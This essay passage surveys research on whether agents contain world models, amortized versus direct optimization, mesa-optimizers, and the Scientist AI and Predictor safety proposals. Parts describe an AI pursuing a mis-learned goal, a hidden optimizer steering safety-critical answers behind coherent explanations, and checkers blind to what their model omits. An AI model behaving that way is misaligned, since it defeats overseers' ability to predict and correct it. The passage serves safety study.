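Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other, so the corridor would need a way back from its exits. The agent receives a goal instead of a reward. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach room B, then return to the fork", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

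The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or architecture. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can compute an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

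For a transition with a probability of 90% and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 14 percentage points at depth 11 and within 4.5 points at depth 101. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the estimate is within 4.5 points at depth 901. For a rare event with a probability of 1%, the error limit for the first agent at depth 101 is 1.5 points. This is more than the probability itself, so a competent agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

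To obtain the estimate, the observer offers the agent either-or goals. Suppose a door sometimes sticks, and the agent must try it ten times. The agent can aim for the door to open at most r times or more than r times, and its actions reveal which it has chosen. If the door opens 70% of the time, the chance of more than 6 openings is 65% and the chance of more than 7 is 38%. A perfect agent therefore aims for "more than r" up to r = 6 and switches to "at most r" at r = 7. From that switch, the observer can conclude that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 tries and a switch at 70, the range narrows to between 69.4% and 70.4%. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

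Richens and colleagues trained agents on random movements in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered goals of greater depth n.

Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can become general without learning a world model, even if its developers never give it one. This is a stronger result than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite for the claim that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues explain that the theorem shows only that a certain kind of controller acts deterministically, which is true even of a controller that always does the same thing.

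### What the theorem leaves out

An agent trained for a single goal doesn't need such a model. The rule "go right at the fork" works in every building where right is the better way, so nobody could reconstruct the corridor from it. The chess networks of AlphaZero and Leela also have one goal, to win, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The theorem also excludes agents with short horizons. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent reveals nothing about the transition probabilities if its goals concern only the next state. Such an agent has to identify the action most likely to produce the result, but it doesn't have to estimate that likelihood. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original result to agents that see only part of the state, and shows that less general agents already contain enough information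 to compute a model.

An agent that can pursue new goals may still fail when its environment changes. Suppose a warning light comes on whenever a door jams. An agent can predict both perfectly without knowing whether the jam triggers the light or a fault in the light's circuit jams the door. Those predictions are enough for any goal while the building stays the same. But if someone disconnects the light, the agent needs to know which causes which. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

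The theorem supports part of the argument that a world model limits what a policy can do. A policy can't be reliably good at a wide range of long tasks unless it has learned how the world works, so ignorance limits a stored policy as it limits a planner. But the theorem shows only that a model can be recovered from the policy, not that the policy uses one to plan or that the model is a separate part of it. If a developer deleted the cellar from the recovered model, the policy would act as before, because the recovered model is only a copy.

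The copy could still help people predict what an agent will do, and Richens and colleagues propose using it to check plans for safety. The number of questions needed to make the copy is an obstacle. Even their 20-state world has up to 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transitions, and testing 50 thresholds for each takes up to 100,000 questions. They leave larger-scale methods to future research.

### Do the training data limit a stored policy?

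Beren Millidge's *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* also argues that amortized optimization differs in safety from what he calls direct optimization, such as planning at the moment of action. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can act in ways completely unlike its past behaviour, so its designers depend on getting the reward function right. An amortized agent should stay closer to what its data support. Its designers can shape the dataset as well as the reward, and he considers sudden jumps in ability less likely.

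His example is a language model asked for a textbook from 2100 that solves a problem nobody has solved yet. Its training text contains no such book but does include people's guesses at the answer, so a better model will produce more convincing guesses.

The example applies to models that only imitate text. AlphaGo Zero's raw network also stores answers, but it learned them from its own searches, so the level of human play did not limit it. DeepSeek-R1 likewise trained on solutions it found by trial and error. In both cases, how good the policy can become depends on what the search or exploration that produced its data could find.

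One commenter on Millidge's essay argued that amortized optimization isn't benign in itself, because people can describe any behaviour, including a dangerous agent's, as modelling a distribution. Another doubted that known scaling laws, which describe performance on familiar kinds of data, can predict how a network will act on unfamiliar kinds. A longer response, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, treats direct and amortized optimization as two ends of a spectrum. This view fits systems that combine the two, such as MuZero and TD-MPC2, and Millidge expects advanced systems to be mostly amortized hybrids.

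Millidge himself raises the most serious difficulty for his safety argument, which is that an amortized policy might learn to search internally. Its behaviour in a new situation would then depend on what that search finds, and could differ a lot from the training data. He thought this would be hard within one pass through a network of fixed depth, and easier across several passes that hand on information. The Sokoban networks, whose plans improve over repeated rounds, and language models that write out their reasoning both fit that expectation. A commenter thought he was too confident about single passes, since nobody knows what they can implement.

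### When training produces a search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues analysed this possibility earlier, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that does this. Its objective comes from training, and the developers don't specify it directly.

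A simple model in the paper suggests when training would favour a learned search. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend, and the agent will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Building a search that contributes x bits each time it runs costs f(x) bits. Training divides the rest among the N situations as ready-made responses, so each situation gets

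(P − f(x)) / N + x

With P = 1,000 and, for illustration, f(x) = 5x², the best choices are:

| Kinds of situation | Bits from stored responses | Bits from search | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5 | 1 | 100.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 1 |

In a narrow domain, a policy can handle nearly every situation with stored responses, but in a varied one it performs better if training builds a search into it. Hubinger and colleagues add that pressure for compact networks and the ability to save intermediate results favour search, while a penalty on running time discourages it.

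In the model, f(x) doesn't depend on N, on the assumption that optimization is a general algorithm that is the same in every environment. The argument that a world model sets a planner's limits depends on the same assumption. The Sokoban network is a reason to doubt it, since the network's search and its knowledge of the game share the same weights. If every new domain needs its own search mechanism, f(x) grows with N and the advantage of a learned search shrinks.

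A policy that learns to search can become better at pursuing the wrong goal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns rewards for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, and it may learn to search for red things instead of doors. Placed in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would plan competent routes to the furniture. Knowing what the agent understands about mazes isn't enough to predict this, because the error is in its objective.

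Goal-directed behaviour and strong play do not prove that a network searches. A commenter on Millidge's essay suggests that large-scale training could produce goal-directed behaviour through heuristics alone. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network playing chess well without a search program would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Networks now play at about master level in a single forward pass, and researchers have found look-ahead in them but no general search. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them.

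### LeCun's planner and its fast policy

Some designers, including Yann LeCun in a 2022 position paper, deliberately keep the world model and the planner separate. Benzon's *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* reproduces the paper's abstract, which describes a configurable world model and planning at several time horizons. The planner looks for actions whose predicted results score low on a cost function, and the designers build the basic costs into the agent.

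Planning every action this way is slow, so LeCun also has the planner train a fast policy to output the actions the planner would have chosen. The agent can then use this policy for familiar tasks. This amortizes planning in an architecture that otherwise keeps its model and planner separate.

Like any stored policy, the fast policy responds to a change in the costs only after more training. The separate model and costs therefore limit the agent directly only while the planner is in control. The design makes retraining easier, because the corrected planner can produce the new training data and take over in the meantime.

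### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI that would answer questions without pursuing goals. Its world model generates theories of cause and effect, weighted by how simple they are and how well they fit the data. A separate inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the answer's probability.

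The paper's case for this separation is that describing how something works is much simpler than answering every question about it. The rules of Go fit in about a page of code, but playing it well takes a large neural network. Working backwards from effects to causes, as from symptoms to a disease, takes especially heavy computation, so the inference machine is a neural network that amortizes this work. It can train on examples the world model generates, much as Dreamer's actor trains on imagined futures.

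The network's answers would match what the theories imply if training were unlimited, but with limited training they may not, and a reader can't find the mismatches by inspecting the theories. The paper accepts that the network's quick answers will generally remain uninterpretable, like a physicist's intuition about flowing water, although users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations. It also proposes using extra computation when answering difficult questions.

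The separation also leaves a gap in one of the paper's safety arguments. A theory with a hidden agenda needs extra instructions, and each extra bit halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. But the inference network's weights don't come from that prior, so this argument doesn't cover them. For the network, the paper relies on the looser argument that secret planning would take up some of its limited capacity and make it less accurate elsewhere.

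Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address this gap and draw the main dividing line elsewhere, between prediction and choice. A network called the Predictor estimates probabilities, with help from a learned Explainer that suggests intermediate statements. Ordinary, inspectable code decides what to do with the estimates, and withholds an answer if the Predictor expects that releasing it would add too much risk of harm. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The paper proves, under stated conditions, that

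chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards that pattern.

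The inequality doesn't show that C and R are small in a real network, and the arguments that they are small are partly informal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an optimizer hidden in the weights might give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Their bound also doesn't cover the safety of agents that developers build on top of the Predictor.

### Narrow policies and outside checks

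A stored policy often does less than its model would allow. The model of the corridor contains a route to each exit, but the policy "go right" uses only one. Developers can use this gap to limit what an agent does. The 2025 Scientist AI paper suggests training narrow agents on limited data, or distilling them from a more general system, and restricting their actions to one domain, such as driving. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest narrow tasks, because training on them is less likely to produce a policy that runs its own search. The agent's limits then come from its training tasks and permitted actions, even if the model behind it was broad.

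These limits are harder to verify than a gap in a planner's model. A developer can confirm that a table has no entry for the cellar, but has to test a neural policy to find out whether it can reach the cellar, and tests cover only the situations someone tried. Removing the ability usually means retraining the policy and testing it again.

A separate world model can still restrict a stored policy if it checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out, as the guardrail in Scientist AI does. But a checker needs a different kind of model from a planner. If a model leaves out the cellar, a planner using it can't aim for the cellar, and a checker using it can't detect that the policy is heading there.
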